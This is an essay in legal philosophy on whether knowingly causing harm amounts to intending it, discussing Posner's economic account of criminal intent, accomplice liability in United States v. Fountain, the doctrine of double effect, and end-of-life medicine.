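The managers in the railway argument have only statistical knowledge that people will die. Suppose instead that a train driver sees a man trapped on the line ahead and doesn't brake, only because a delay would cost the company money. He knows that he will kill this man, and hardly anyone would excuse him. But like the managers, he gains only by saving the cost of preventing the death, not from the death itself. If Posner's remark about gain shows that the managers lack intent, it shows that the driver lacks it too. Someone who holds the narrow view can accept that and convict him on another ground. Someone who holds the broad view will say that the driver intends the death and that the managers do not, because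 their knowledge is statistical.

Now suppose that braking would derail the train and kill many passengers. The driver is just as certain that the man will die, but most people would think he was right to carry on. They could agree on this while disagreeing about whether he intends the death, because his justification would clear him of guilt either way.

The railway example is therefore a good argument against treating everyone who is certain of causing a death as a murderer. It also supports the limit the third Restatement suggests for the knowledge test. But it leaves open whether a person who knows that a particular act will kill a particular man intends to kill him. Showing that he does not requires an argument about what intention is, such as Bratman's account of plans.

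### Selling a gun to a murderer

In the same article, Posner took a stricter view of people who knowingly help murderers. He compared two merchants. One sells a fancy dress to a woman he knows is a prostitute, and the other sells a gun to a man who says he is planning a murder. Punishing the dress seller would achieve little, because prostitution is a minor offence and the woman could easily shop where nobody knew her occupation. In the gun seller's case, punishment could help prevent a killing. Posner noted in a footnote that even the gun seller would go unpunished under the increasingly popular rule that an accomplice must share the criminal's purpose. He thought the "better economic view" would not require a shared purpose if the crime was very grave.

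Three months before the article appeared, Posner put this view into law in his opinion for the Seventh Circuit in *United States v. Fountain* (1985). The appeal arose from the murders of two guards on the same day at a maximum-security prison in Marion, Illinois. In Posner's account, guards were escorting one of the killers, Thomas Silverstein, in handcuffs from the shower to his cell when he stopped at the cell of another prisoner, Randy Gometz, and put his hands inside. A guard heard the handcuffs click open and saw Gometz lift his shirt to show a home-made knife in his waistband. Silverstein took the knife and stabbed a guard named Clutts 29 times, killing him.

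A jury convicted Gometz of aiding the murder, and he argued on appeal that the evidence was insufficient. Most federal courts by then followed Learned Hand's test from *Peoni*, under which an accomplice must want the crime to succeed. Posner's opinion for the Seventh Circuit relaxed that test for murder, holding that someone who supplies a murder weapon is guilty of aiding the murder if he "knew the purpose for which it would be used". Posner described this reading of the statute as consistent with precedent but not compelled by it. He also repeated the comparison between the dress and the gun, this time with a customer who wanted to kill his mother-in-law.

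The court then had to decide whether the jury could find that Gometz knew what the knife was for. The handover looked prearranged, and Gometz must have known that Silverstein had already killed three people in prison. He could not plausibly claim he thought Silverstein wanted to hide the knife in his cell, because a prisoner who had slipped his handcuffs was sure to be searched. The court upheld Gometz's conviction and ordered his sentence of 50 to 150 years replaced with life imprisonment, the only sentence the statute allowed.

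The gun dealer gains nothing from the mother-in-law's death and wants only the price of the gun. If gaining nothing from killing clears the railway managers, it should clear him too. The two positions are consistent only because the Seventh Circuit's opinion said that the dealer's knowledge is enough to make him an accomplice, not that he intends the killing. Awareness can thus remain distinct from intent, but the distinction no longer determines who is guilty of the most serious crimes.

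Posner's dress seller and gun dealer each know what a particular customer is going to do, and both want only to be paid. Although they have the same attitude to the customer's crime, Posner treated them differently because of how serious the crime is and how much good a conviction would do. He could defend the railway managers in the same way, since the gun dealer can avoid helping the murderer by refusing one sale, whereas the managers might have to close their crossings or stop their trains.

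A manufacturer that sells a million guns may be sure that some will end up with murderers, but it does not know any particular buyer's purpose. It is more like the railway than the dealer, and the rule in *Fountain*, as worded, does not cover it. The decision therefore fits best with a limited reading of the railway example, under which knowing statistically that a worthwhile business will cause harm is not enough for guilt, but knowing of a particular planned killing can be.

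*Fountain* remains an exception to the usual federal rule. *2478. What Is Not Aiding And Abetting*, in the Justice Department's guidance for prosecutors, states that awareness of a crime does not make someone an accomplice to it. But the US Supreme Court has since given knowledge a larger role for people who take part in the crime themselves. In *Rosemond v. United States*, Kagan (2014) held that someone who actively takes part in a violent or drug-trafficking crime, knowing in advance that a confederate will use or carry a gun, aids the offence of using or carrying a gun during that crime. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction accordingly tells jurors that such a participant acts "with the intent to facilitate the crime". It also offers judges optional wording requiring that he learned of the crime while he still had a realistic opportunity to withdraw.

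A drug dealer who goes ahead with a sale after learning that his partner is armed has joined the venture, unlike a shopkeeper who sells the partner the gun. The Supreme Court expressly left open what would make a gun-shop owner an accomplice if he knew but did not care how a criminal would use the weapon.

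## Is intent the investment of resources in an outcome?

Posner ends his railway argument by defining criminal intent as intending something the law forbids and pursuing it "by investing resources in its attainment". Someone who pays a contract killer invests in a death, and a burglar who buys a crowbar invests in a burglary. A railway spends money on track, trains and staff, but nothing on getting people killed at crossings.

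The definition is attractive partly because investing resources leaves evidence. A court cannot observe a defendant's thoughts, but it can find out what he bought, where he went and how long he waited. If intending an outcome consists in investing resources in it, a jury could use this evidence to decide whether he intended it. The definition would also support the narrow view without any theory of plans or reasons, since people rarely invest resources in side effects.

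### A negative burden

The idea predates the definition. In *An economic theory of intentional torts*, Landes and Posner (1981) tried to explain why a person who deliberately harms someone normally owes damages whether or not he took reasonable care. They started from the Hand formula, which compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the expected loss, PL.

Hylton (2010), in *Intent in Tort Law*, summarises their reasoning. Most precautions take money or effort, but a man can avoid killing his neighbour by doing nothing, which takes less effort than killing him. The burden of precaution (B) is therefore negative. The probability of harm (P) is high, because people are more likely to cause a harm if they are trying to. Since a negative burden is smaller than any expected loss, a court need not weigh the two in each case.

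Posner later used this reasoning to distinguish the umbrella thief from a diner who takes the wrong umbrella by mistake. He gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose an umbrella is worth $30. The honest diner could rule out a mistake by spending $2 worth of time checking, and if he doesn't check, he has a 1 per cent chance of taking the wrong one. B is $2 and PL is 30 cents, so he is not even negligent if he doesn't check. The thief spends $5 going to the restaurant only to steal an umbrella, and has a 90 per cent chance of leaving with one. Staying at home would have saved him the $5, so B is minus $5, while PL is $27.

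These figures also suggest why only the thief should face a criminal penalty. If everyone who took the wrong umbrella had to pay a $1,000 fine, an honest diner who didn't check would face an expected fine of $10. He would spend $2 on checking to avoid it, even though checking prevents an expected loss of only 30 cents. Posner worried about this kind of waste. The same fine might deter the thief without the loss of anything useful.

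### What the thief gives up

The burden is no longer negative if we count the benefit the thief gives up by not taking his neighbour's property. Hylton reports that Ellis (1983) made this objection in a comment on *An economic theory of intentional torts*. Suppose it is pouring with rain, and the thief would get $40 worth of use from the umbrella. By staying at home, he saves $5 but gives up a 90 per cent chance of that $40 benefit, which is worth $36, so B is $31. That is more than the owner's expected loss of $27, so the theft would be reasonable by the Hand formula.

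Posner's best reply is that a thief who values the umbrella at $40 can offer the owner $35 for it, which would leave both better off. Fisher (2014), in *Economic Analysis of Criminal Law*, writes that the main function of criminal law in Posner's theory is to stop people from bypassing the market when transaction costs are low. If the thief cannot afford $35, Posner would deny that the umbrella is worth more to him than to the owner, because Posner measured the value of what a person does not own by what that person is willing and able to pay.

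This reply is harder to apply to violence, because a man who attacks someone out of hatred could not have bought the same satisfaction from his victim. Posner answered that such an attack cannot make society wealthier, even if the attacker enjoys it more than the victim suffers. Klick and MacDonald, in *Deterrence and Liability for Intentional Torts*, add that the gain from a battery is generally smaller than the victim's loss. They also found that murder rates rose by more than 5 per cent when American states capped damages for non-economic losses, which suggests that some violent people respond to how much they would have to pay for causing harm.

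Landes and Posner (1987), in *The Economic Structure of Tort Law*, put the wrongdoer's gain into the model explicitly. The Taiwanese legal scholar Tze-Shiou Chien sets out their formula in a critique of it, *An Economic Analysis of Intentional Torts* (2007). With simpler letters, the social cost of a deliberate harm is

p(D − G) + V + W,

where p is the probability that the harm occurs, D is the victim's loss, G is the wrongdoer's gain, V is what the victim spends on protection, and W is what the wrongdoer spends on causing the harm. In an ordinary accident, p falls as the injurer spends more, because he is buying safety. In this model, p rises with W, because he is buying harm. This is the mathematical form of the idea that intent is investment.

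If D is at least as large as G, the cost is lowest when neither side spends anything. Suppose the umbrella thief would get only $20 worth of use from an umbrella that its owner values at $30. His trip has an expected cost of 0.9 × $10 + $5, or $14, while staying home costs nothing. But if he would get $40 worth of use from it, the expected cost is 0.9 × −$10 + $5, or −$4, and the theft makes society better off.

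Chien objected that Landes and Posner assume that D is at least as large as G instead of measuring either. When someone's gain might exceed the victim's loss, they have to ask whether he could have bargained for what he took, but their formula does not include bargaining costs. This need not be a problem for Posner, who thought theft was wasteful because it avoided the market. But the objection suggests that the model explains why the law should discourage certain deliberate acts without explaining what makes them deliberate.

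### A brick over a quiet road

The 1987 book also changed the test for inferring intent. According to Hylton, Landes and Posner no longer relied on a negative burden, but inferred intent when the probability of harm is very high or when the burden of avoiding the harm is extremely small, given its probability.

A punch on the nose meets the first condition, since the attacker must know that it will probably hurt. Someone who drops bricks towards a highway from above illustrates the second. If there is little traffic, he will probably miss. But if one brick in a thousand hits a car, causing an average loss of $2 million, the expected loss is $2,000 a brick. He could avoid it by not dropping the brick, giving up at most a moment's amusement.

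Intentional wrongs are thus at one end of a scale. If avoiding a harm would cost nearly as much as the expected loss, failing to avoid it is ordinary negligence. If it would cost much less, the failure is reckless, and if it would cost almost nothing by comparison, the harm is intentional. Hylton thinks this version avoids Ellis's objection. Even if the man gets a dollar's worth of fun from dropping a brick, the burden of stopping is still tiny compared with $2,000.

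The revised test has little to do with investing in harm. In Chien's account of the example, the man is trying to hit a particular car and injure the people inside, so he plainly intends to injure them, although he will probably fail. Hylton's version includes no such aim. A bored teenager who drops bricks to watch them shatter might have the same B, P and L, but he would normally count as reckless, like the reveller who fires a gun into the air. The high-probability condition is also too broad. It covers the factory bomber and anyone else who is nearly certain of causing harm, so it comes close to treating awareness as intent, which Posner had warned against in 1985.

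Landes and Posner could reply that they were describing what a court should infer, not what intent is. Hylton takes a similar approach to intent in general. He thinks courts ask whether an average person who knew what the defendant must have known would have acted that way only if he meant to cause harm, or was at least content to cause it as a step towards something else. Few people have an innocent reason for dropping bricks onto a road, so the inference will often be correct. But it could be wrong about the teenager, and that is possible only if his intention is different from the costs and probabilities.

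### Where the definition and the formula disagree

Hylton's own objection concerns a starving man who steals bread after his neighbour refuses to give him any. If we value the starving man's life at $10 million and the bread at $5, the burden of not taking the bread far exceeds the owner's loss, yet the law still holds him liable for an intentional tort. Landes and Posner cannot dismiss this burden as a private matter, because any responsible account of social costs would include a death from starvation.

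They could reply that holding him liable need not imply that he should have gone hungry. Chien takes this view of another starving person, who breaks into a cabin in the wilderness. Taking the food may be lawful, but he should pay for it afterwards. Damages would then be the price of the bread. This is a reasonable view of what the starving man should owe, but accepting it means giving up the claim that he owes it because he could easily have avoided the harm.

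He certainly intends to take the bread, whatever he owes. He goes to his neighbour's house and puts effort into getting the bread, so his act is intentional under Posner's definition even though it is reasonable by the Hand formula.

Posner's discussion of failed attempts includes a case with the opposite figures. A man who wants to kill his enemy makes a voodoo doll and stabs it, believing that this will work. He has invested time and materials in his enemy's death, and it is hard to deny that he intends it, but P is zero. Posner saw no point in imprisoning him, since that would prevent no crimes. The Hand formula measures how dangerous and unjustified an act is, while the definition concerns what the person is trying to achieve, so an objection to one is not always an objection to the other.

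Hylton also complains that Landes and Posner do not explain why different torts require different kinds of intent. To commit trespass, a person need only know that he is walking on land, even if he thinks the land is his own. For battery, he must be aware of the immediate physical result of his act, such as his foot striking someone's leg, but need not foresee an injury. Assault requires an intent to harm someone or to put them in fear of harm. Hylton argues that the standard is higher for assault partly because a lower one would discourage speech, which often accompanies conduct that might seem threatening.

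Someone who digs up his neighbour's garden, thinking it is his own, invests effort in digging but none in harming his neighbour. Following the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, Hylton argues that the digger should still pay. He expected to bear the cost of any damage himself, and it would be odd if he escaped that cost because the garden turned out to belong to someone else. This is a good reason for making him pay, but it applies whether or not he tried to harm anyone. Posner can therefore reply that "intent" in trespass is a different and much weaker notion, and that he was defining *criminal* intent. Landes and Posner cannot give the same reply for their 1981 theory, because it was about torts.

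### Acting on impulse and doing nothing

Chien's most direct criticism is that investment describes premeditation, which is only one kind of intention. A driver happens to see an enemy walking ahead and, without slowing, runs him down and kills him. He has bought nothing, made no special journey and lost no time. W is therefore zero in the formula, but the driver plainly meant to kill him.

Landes and Posner could count smaller efforts as resources, such as turning the steering wheel or pressing the accelerator. A man who throws a punch during an argument would then be investing half a second of muscular effort in hurting someone. The definition would cover these cases, but the amount invested would no longer matter. Since almost everything people do takes some effort, the definition could separate intended outcomes from side effects only by what the effort was for.

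They might instead count the punishment that the driver risks. Fisher includes expected punishment among the costs of a crime, along with burglary tools and gloves. But a person risks punishment for harms he merely foresees as well as for harms he aims at. If risking punishment for a death counted as investing in it, the aircraft bomber would be investing in the crew's deaths too.

Omissions are more difficult, because the person may save resources. Suppose a father stops feeding his baby so that the baby will die. He spends less than before, but he intends the death as clearly as if he had bought poison. Hylton recounts Holmes's example of someone who leaves an infant alone in the cold without food, sincerely hoping that a stranger will find and care for it. Holmes was willing to call this an intent to murder, since he thought intent required only knowledge of facts from which an ordinary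 person would foresee the harm. On the narrow view, this person does not intend the infant's death, while someone who abandons an infant in the same place so that it will die does, although neither has spent anything on the death.

A defender of the investment account could point to what each person would do next. If a stranger stopped to help, the person who wanted the infant dead might send her away, while the other would be relieved. This difference is real, and the defense resembles Bratman's view that intentions guide people's efforts. But if no stranger comes, neither person has to make any effort. The defense therefore changes the original definition considerably, by counting resources that a person *would* invest if he needed to.

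### What the aircraft bomber pays for

The aircraft bomber buys a bomb, an insurance policy, and perhaps some cargo worth insuring. He would have to buy the same things if the crew had parachutes and were sure to survive. He spends money on the explosion and the payout but none on the deaths, so on Posner's definition he does not intend to kill.

In *An Economic Analysis of the Criminal Law as a Preference-Shaping Policy*, Dau-Schmidt (1990) objects to Posner's remark that railway managers derive no benefit from killing. Someone who kills a favourite aunt for her inheritance also benefits only indirectly from the death, but is still a murderer. This is a fair criticism of a test based on direct benefit, but a weaker one of the definition of intent as investment in an outcome, because the killer has to spend effort on the aunt's death in order to inherit. The bomber, by contrast, would receive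 his payout for the lost cargo whether or not the crew died.

The 1987 test gives the opposite result. Suppose the bomb costs $5,000, the policy pays $1 million, and we value the lives of the four crew members at $10 million each. Even if we follow Ellis and count the forgone payout as part of the bomber's burden of leaving the aircraft alone, that burden is $995,000, while the expected loss from the crew's deaths is about $40 million. Since those deaths are also nearly certain, a court applying the test should infer that he intended them.

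An economist who wants to punish the bomber as a murderer need not choose between these verdicts. Under the American felony murder rule, someone who causes a death while committing a serious crime such as robbery can be guilty of murder without intending to kill. Posner defended the rule by arguing that a robber can avoid this liability by not robbing anyone, and that society loses nothing if he becomes too cautious to rob. The bomber could likewise have avoided killing the crew by giving up his fraud.

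### What makes spending an investment

Spending is often good evidence of intention. Suppose a $5,000 bomb was enough to bring the aircraft down, but the bomber paid another $2,000 for a second device under the pilot's seat. The insurance doesn't explain the extra expense, but a wish to kill the pilot would.

But he could intend the pilot's death without spending anything extra. Suppose two flights would carry his cargo for the same price, and he chooses one because his enemy is the pilot and he wants him dead. His accounts would look the same if he had chosen by tossing a coin. Posner could say that the whole cost of the bomb is now an investment in both the payout and the death. That seems right, but only because of the man's reason for choosing the flight.

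People can also intend things before they have spent anything on them. Posner described a man who tells a friend, "I intend to rob that bank," but does nothing towards it. He is not guilty of attempted robbery. This makes economic sense, because he is much less likely to rob a bank than someone the guards catch on the verge of robbing one, and it is a good reason to require some investment before punishing him. But he may still be telling the truth about his intention, and if he later buys a mask, that intention will explain why he bought it. The intention couldn't explain the purchase if it simply consisted in purchases like that one.

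In Dau-Schmidt's own theory, a person's acts are evidence of what he wants. He argued that one purpose of punishment is to change preferences that conflict with social norms, and that courts look for intent because it reveals such preferences. If so, buying a second bomb matters because it is evidence of what the buyer wants, and a confession could provide the same evidence without any purchase.

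Posner's definition also leaves the general notion of intent unexplained. It treats criminal intent as a kind of intent, picked out by its forbidden object and the resources behind it. This does not make it circular in the way that Hylton finds William Prosser's definition of intent in tort law to be. Prosser, who wrote a leading American handbook on torts, described it as an intent to invade someone's interests in a way that the law will not allow. But to know which invasions the law forbids, we first need to know what intent it requires.

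Even with the word "intent" removed from the definition, we still need to know when spending resources counts as investing them in a particular outcome. If it counts whenever it makes the outcome more likely, the aircraft bomber invests in the crew's deaths, and a railway invests in deaths at crossings whenever it adds a train to the timetable. If it counts only when someone spends *in order to* bring the outcome about, neither the bomber nor the railway invests in those deaths. But then we have explained intention using the idea of acting for an end, which is the idea we wanted to understand.

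A more promising approach is to ask whether the person would have acted differently if his spending had not made the outcome more likely. The aunt's killer would have kept her money, while the aircraft bomber would have bought the same bomb. This version avoids the word "intent", and it can handle the choice between two flights if "spending" includes choices that use no resources. But it is then close to Duff's account of acting because of a desire and a belief. It also has the closeness problem, since a terror bomber might pay just as much for bombs that only made civilians look dead.

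Economists can also analyse mens rea without any notion of investment. *An Economic Analysis of Criminal Intent and Willful Blindness* (Parameswaran, 2021) grades guilt according to belief. In its model, an act is harmful if certain facts are true and beneficial otherwise, and the person is guilty only if the facts are true and he thought this sufficiently likely. Suppose taking an umbrella without checking whose it is produces a net benefit of $2 if it is his own and a net harm of $18 if it is someone else's. Taking it is worthwhile only if the chance that it is someone else's is below 10 per cent, because at 10 per cent the expected benefit (0.9 × $2) equals the expected harm (0.1 × $18). In the simplest version of the model, nearly everyone would make the efficient choice if the law punished people who took someone else's umbrella when they thought that chance was above 10 per cent.

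Parameswaran can also represent the Model Penal Code's category of knowledge by raising the required level of belief. The aircraft bomber would meet even that standard, because he is practically certain that the crew will die. But a man who blew up the same aircraft in order to kill the crew might be equally certain, so grading the two by their beliefs would not distinguish them. The Code's category of purpose adds a motive to awareness, and Parameswaran credits Posner with addressing this "motivational" side of mens rea.

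## Is knowingly causing harm as blameworthy as intending it?

Suppose the narrow view is right, and a man who blows up an aircraft for the insurance does not intend to kill the crew. A court still has to decide whether he deserves less blame, or a shorter sentence, than a man who blows up the same aircraft because he wants the crew dead. Philosophers who agree about what intention is can disagree about this. They also disagree about whether intention affects whether an act is permissible. That question is separate from blame, since people sometimes do the right thing for a contemptible reason.

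### What double effect allows

Historians usually trace the principle of double effect to Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century discussion of killing in self-defence. Augustine had condemned such killing by private citizens. Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, here saving the defender's life and killing the attacker, and that the defender need not intend the attacker's death. But he added that the defender must not use more force than he needs.

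Later Catholic writers developed this into a list of conditions. Lyons (2006), in *Balancing Acts*, who argues that the same reasoning underlies the law of negligence, gives four:

- Apart from the harm, the act must be unobjectionable.
- The harm must not be what produces the good effect.
- The good effect must be important enough to justify causing the harm.
- The agent must not intend the harm, either as an end or as a means.

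The factory bomber meets these conditions if the factory is important enough, but the terror bomber does not, however much his raid would shorten the war. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Walzer argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must also accept some extra risk or burden to reduce it. A pilot who could spare people living near the factory by flying lower might have to do so, even if that made him easier to shoot down.

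In the Catholic tradition, the ban on intentionally killing the innocent has no exceptions. Secular defenders of double effect usually make a weaker claim. In *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless build on Quinn's version and hold that, other things being equal, harming people by involving them in a plan requires a stronger justification than harming them as a by-product of it. On this view, shortening the war by a month might justify a raid that killed twenty people as a side effect, but not one that killed twenty people to frighten the rest.

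Neither version implies that intending harm is always wrong. A surgeon who amputates a gangrenous leg intends to remove it, and a dentist may deliberately cause pain to find a bad tooth. These patients benefit and have normally consented. The principle's defenders have to explain why intending harm is especially bad when the person harmed does not benefit.

### What is worse about aiming at harm?

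Thomas Nagel gave one explanation of why intending harm might be worse than knowingly causing it in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). After a road accident, a man needs a car to get his injured friends to hospital. The only car nearby belongs to a frightened old woman, and he could make her give up the keys by twisting her grandchild's arm. If he does this and the child does not cry out, he has to twist harder. A child's pain is normally a reason to stop, but he has to treat it as something to achieve. If he later drives his friends over a rough road, knowing that it will hurt them, he can still slow down for the worst bumps.

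Duff looked instead at what happens to the victim. Someone who dies of a heart attack and someone who is murdered with poison both lose their lives, but he thought that the murder victim also suffers an attack on her life, and that an attack is by definition intended to do harm. He compared murder with rape, where we cannot describe the harm without mentioning what another person did. If Duff is right, the terror bomber and the factory bomber do different things to the people they kill, even if those people die in the same way.

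Quinn's complaint that such agents presume other people are available for their purposes fits two familiar cases. We admire a soldier who throws himself on a grenade, using his own body to shield others. If he instead pushes a comrade onto it, the grenade still kills one person and spares the others, but he has used somebody else's body without permission.

Finnis and other Catholic philosophers put more weight on how a choice affects the person who makes it. Lyons argues similarly that people form their characters most strongly through the results they intend. He therefore treats intended harm as normally culpable "without further analysis", but merely foreseen harm as culpable only if causing it was unreasonable. This seems the weakest of the four explanations, because a pilot who has bombed fifty factories, each time accepting that the families next door would die, has presumably also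 shaped his character by accepting those deaths.

### The argument for equal blame

In 1996, the American philosopher Michael Gorr proposed a way to distinguish intending from foreseeing, while denying that the distinction marks any difference in culpability. He was willing to assume that someone who wants a harm for its own sake is worse than someone who only foresees it, but he denied that causing harm as a *means* is worse than causing it as a side effect.

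The two pilots show why this is plausible. The terror bomber does not want the children dead for its own sake and, like the factory bomber, would be glad to win the war without killing anyone. Each pilot knows how many children will die, could prevent the deaths by turning back, and thinks victory is worth the children's lives. Gorr believed that culpability depends entirely on a person's psychological states. If the state that matters is willingness to sacrifice the children for victory, the pilots are equally culpable.

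Duff described a more general argument for the same conclusion. Suppose the main purpose of criminal law is to prevent harms such as death, and that it is just to punish only people who had a fair chance to avoid causing them. Responsibility then depends on knowledge and control. Someone who knows he will kill has more of both than someone who carelessly overlooks a danger, so he deserves a heavier sentence. But someone who is certain his bomb will kill has the same knowledge and control whether or not he aims to kill.

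Nagel could answer that the terror bomber is willing to do more than the factory bomber, because he would follow the children if they moved. That is true, but Gorr can reply that it shows how dangerous the terror bomber is, not how much blame he deserves for this raid. Gorr left open the possibility that the law should sometimes punish intended harm more severely because of its consequences. If the terror bomber misses the school, he has a reason to come back, whereas the factory bomber will return only if the factory is still standing. A court could base the maximum sentence on culpability and use dangerousness to choose a sentence below it.

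Nagel's argument is stronger when the harm takes sustained effort. A torturer watches for signs that his victim is in pain and responds by continuing. He is already pursuing the pain, not merely disposed to pursue it in other circumstances. A pilot who releases his bombs once and flies home has much less opportunity to show this fault.

Praise is hard to explain if responsibility depends only on knowledge and control. Duff imagined an employer who opens a factory in a poor area because labour is cheap there. She knows that this will help the unemployed, and could have built elsewhere, but she deserves no credit for helping them unless that was part of her reason. If she had known that the factory would poison them, she would have had to answer for the harm whatever her reason was. Duff's account can explain the difference. People ought to attend to the harm they will do, so ignoring it is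 a fault, but they earn no merit for doing good that they don't care about.

Duff nevertheless agreed with Gorr about most killings. He thought that attacking someone's life and knowingly destroying it for some other purpose involve different *kinds* of fault, the second being utter indifference to the victim. But he didn't think that attacking was always worse, and that claim would be hard to defend. A man who smothers his dying wife because she begs him to end her pain intends to kill her, but few people would blame him more than the aircraft bomber.

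### Does intention change what people may do?

T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) opens with an argument against double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon holds that intentions matter when we assess how an agent deliberated, but do not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. His argument begins with someone still deciding what to do. A commander considering a raid needs to know what the target is, how many people will die and whether there is a safer alternative. She does not also need to examine her own intentions. Jonathan Bennett had similarly said in 1981 that the concept of intention belongs in judgments of past actions, not in guidance for people who are deliberating.

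Suppose a patient in agony needs morphine, and the correct dose carries a small risk of killing him. The only doctor on duty hates him and gives the correct dose hoping it will kill him. The doctor's attitude is appalling, but it would be strange for a nurse who knew about it to stop the injection. If the doctor asked what he ought to do, nobody would tell him to leave the patient in pain until his motive improved.

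Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, used this kind of case to argue against Quinn. If an act is wrong whenever the agent does it for objectionable reasons, some acts that double effect should permit are wrong. For example, a pilot might bomb a vital munitions factory partly because he expects the neighbours' deaths to frighten the enemy. He treats the neighbours as available for his purposes, but the raid seems no less permissible than if it had been flown by a pilot who regretted the deaths.

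Scanlon still has to explain why terror bombing is wrong. He argues that the rules of war allow deadly force only where it can be expected to bring a military advantage of the right kind, such as destroying weapons or defeating soldiers, and that frightening the population does not count. The terror bomber therefore acts wrongly, whatever he intends, because nothing in the district could justify bombing it.

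A defender of double effect can reply that people deliberate about plans as well as single acts. A commander who approves terror bombing also approves finding the civilians and following them if they move. She can ask whether she may adopt that plan, and the answer depends on its aim. Scanlon could accept this, because the plan predictably leads to further wrongful acts, but the reply would not show that intention matters when those acts will never be needed.

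Duff's account challenges Scanlon more directly. If a murder victim suffers an attack as well as a death, her killer's intention is part of what he does to her, and so part of the reason not to do it. Discrimination may work the same way. An employer who rejects an applicant because she is a woman wrongs her, even if he could have rejected her for her poor exam results. But it is less clear that a child who dies in a terror raid has a greater complaint than a child who dies beside the factory. Someone who thinks their complaints are equal has little reason to accept Duff's account of killing.

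Even if Scanlon is right, courts can still consider intention when deciding how severely to condemn someone. They are judging past actions, which is where he and Bennett thought intention mattered.

### What governments foresee

David Enoch argued in *Intending, foreseeing, and the state* (2007) that, whatever the moral significance of the distinction between intending and foreseeing in general, we have very good reasons to deny that it has intrinsic moral significance for state action. Individuals might be less responsible for side effects because they have their own lives to lead, and nobody could do that while being as responsible for everything they foresaw as for what they intended. A government has no private life to protect, and its job is to look after the people its policies affect. If a health minister closes a hospital, knowing that fifty patients a year will die on the longer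 journey to the next one, she can't defend the decision by saying that she only aimed to save money.

The argument has consequences for *Feeney*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld a preference for veterans that the legislature knew would exclude most women. If a state is as answerable for what it foresees as for what it aims at, it should not matter morally that Massachusetts acted "in spite of" that effect rather than "because of" it. The state would have to justify the exclusion, which is close to what Justice Marshall wanted. Courts might still have practical reasons for requiring proof of purpose.

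Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, gives an example in which people seem less responsible for harm they foresee than for harm they intend. Terrorists kill their hostages because the authorities refuse to pay a ransom. The authorities knew that this might happen, but they did not kill anyone, and Chappell thinks that double effect helps explain why. Without this kind of limit, people would be responsible for whatever others did in response to their choices. However, it may be the terrorists' own decision to kill, rather than the difference between intending and foreseeing, that limits the authorities' responsibility. If the authorities had known that their own rescue operation would kill the hostages, they could not have blamed anyone else.

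Enoch, in *Foreseeing Intended Harm*, considers a leader who expects that soldiers will commit war crimes if the country goes to war. The leader foresees those crimes but does not intend them, even though the soldiers will intend them. Enoch argues that the crimes are morally relevant but do not necessarily make it wrong to go to war.

His argument about states applies more clearly to legislators deciding what the criminal law should be than to courts judging defendants. A court sentencing a killer is judging an individual's act, and individuals may differ in blame depending on what they intended, even if governments cannot excuse themselves by appealing to their intentions. The argument therefore does not show that criminal courts should ignore what defendants intend.

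### Morphine and the lethal injection

A patient is dying of cancer and in severe pain. One doctor gives her enough morphine to control it, certain that this will shorten her life by a day. Another gives her an injection of potassium chloride, which stops her heart but does nothing for pain. The example lets us compare two doctors who are equally sure that they will hasten a death, though real doctors seldom face the first doctor's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, research reviews have found that opioids rarely hasten death when doctors adjust the dose properly, and the mistaken belief that they do may lead doctors to give patients too little.

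Double effect would have the law permit a doctor to relieve a dying patient's pain with morphine that will foreseeably hasten death, but forbid an injection intended to kill. It permits the morphine only because the pain is severe and the patient is already dying. Giving the same dose for kidney stones would be indefensible, although the doctor would not intend the death in that case either. Critics such as Alison McIntyre conclude that considerations like the severity of the pain and the patient's prognosis, rather than the doctor's intention, are what justify giving the morphine.

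In the 1957 English murder trial of Dr John Bodkin Adams, Justice Devlin told the jury that a doctor may do all that is proper and necessary to relieve pain, even if this incidentally shortens life. The jury acquitted Adams. In 1992, another English jury convicted Dr Nigel Cox of attempted murder for injecting a dying woman with potassium chloride. The judge gave him a suspended sentence, which is hard to explain if everyone who aims at death deserves severe punishment.

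The US Supreme Court relied on double effect in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), when it upheld New York's ban on assisted suicide. The challengers argued that the law treated patients unequally because it let some die by refusing life support but denied others a doctor's help in dying. The Court used the contrast from *Feeney* to answer that a doctor who assists a suicide acts because of the patient's death, while a doctor who relieves pain may act in spite of it. Moreland (2012), in *Mistakes About Intention in the Law of Bioethics*, writes that the plausibility of such bans depends on this distinction. The choice of drug is useful evidence of the doctor's intention because, as Lyons notes, opioids relieve pain but are unreliable for killing, whereas barbiturates kill more reliably and do little for pain.

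The Court also applied double effect to terminal sedation, in which doctors make a dying patient unconscious and withhold artificial food and water. Timothy Quill, the doctor named in the case, and two colleagues objected that doctors who do this often withdraw treatment *in order to* hasten death. Double effect would then forbid a practice that doctors and courts usually accept. The patient's right to refuse treatment is a better justification for the practice, but it does not depend on what her doctor intends.

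On Glanville Williams's broad view of intention, the doctor who gives morphine intends to kill, like the doctor who gives a lethal injection, and needs a justification such as necessity. Gorr would describe the two doctors' intentions differently but blame them equally if they had the same reasons and the same consent. Hardly anyone wants to imprison the doctor who gives morphine, so equal blame is a reason for leniency towards the doctor who gives the injection. That reason is not decisive, because a law allowing lethal injections might be easier to abuse.

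Scanlon holds that if a patient's suffering and her wishes justify ending her life, the doctor's aim cannot make it wrong. In 1997 he and Nagel joined four other philosophers in urging the Supreme Court to recognise a right to assisted suicide. They could agree on this despite disagreeing about double effect, because the doctrine is about causing harm, and death may not be a harm to a dying patient who wants it. Quinn's argument doesn't help the opponents of assisted dying much either, since a doctor who acts at the patient's request is not using her for someone else's purposes. Opponents need another argument, such as an absolute rule against intentional killing or the danger that relatives will pressure patients.

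On Enoch's view, legislators deciding whether to allow lethal injections for patients have to count the harms they foresee from either choice. If they ban the injections, some patients will die in pain they would have chosen to avoid, and if they allow them, some patients may agree to one under pressure. Legislators cannot dismiss either harm just because they don't intend it.

### Equal punishment without calling knowledge intention

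A legal system can decide that people who kill knowingly deserve the same punishment as people who kill intentionally, without deciding that both intended to kill. The Model Penal Code does this by making either purpose or knowledge enough for murder. Duff reached a similar position by distinguishing attack from indifference. He would convict people of murder if, without excuse or justification, they do something they know will cause death, because this shows "utter disregard" for the victim's life even if they did not aim to end it.

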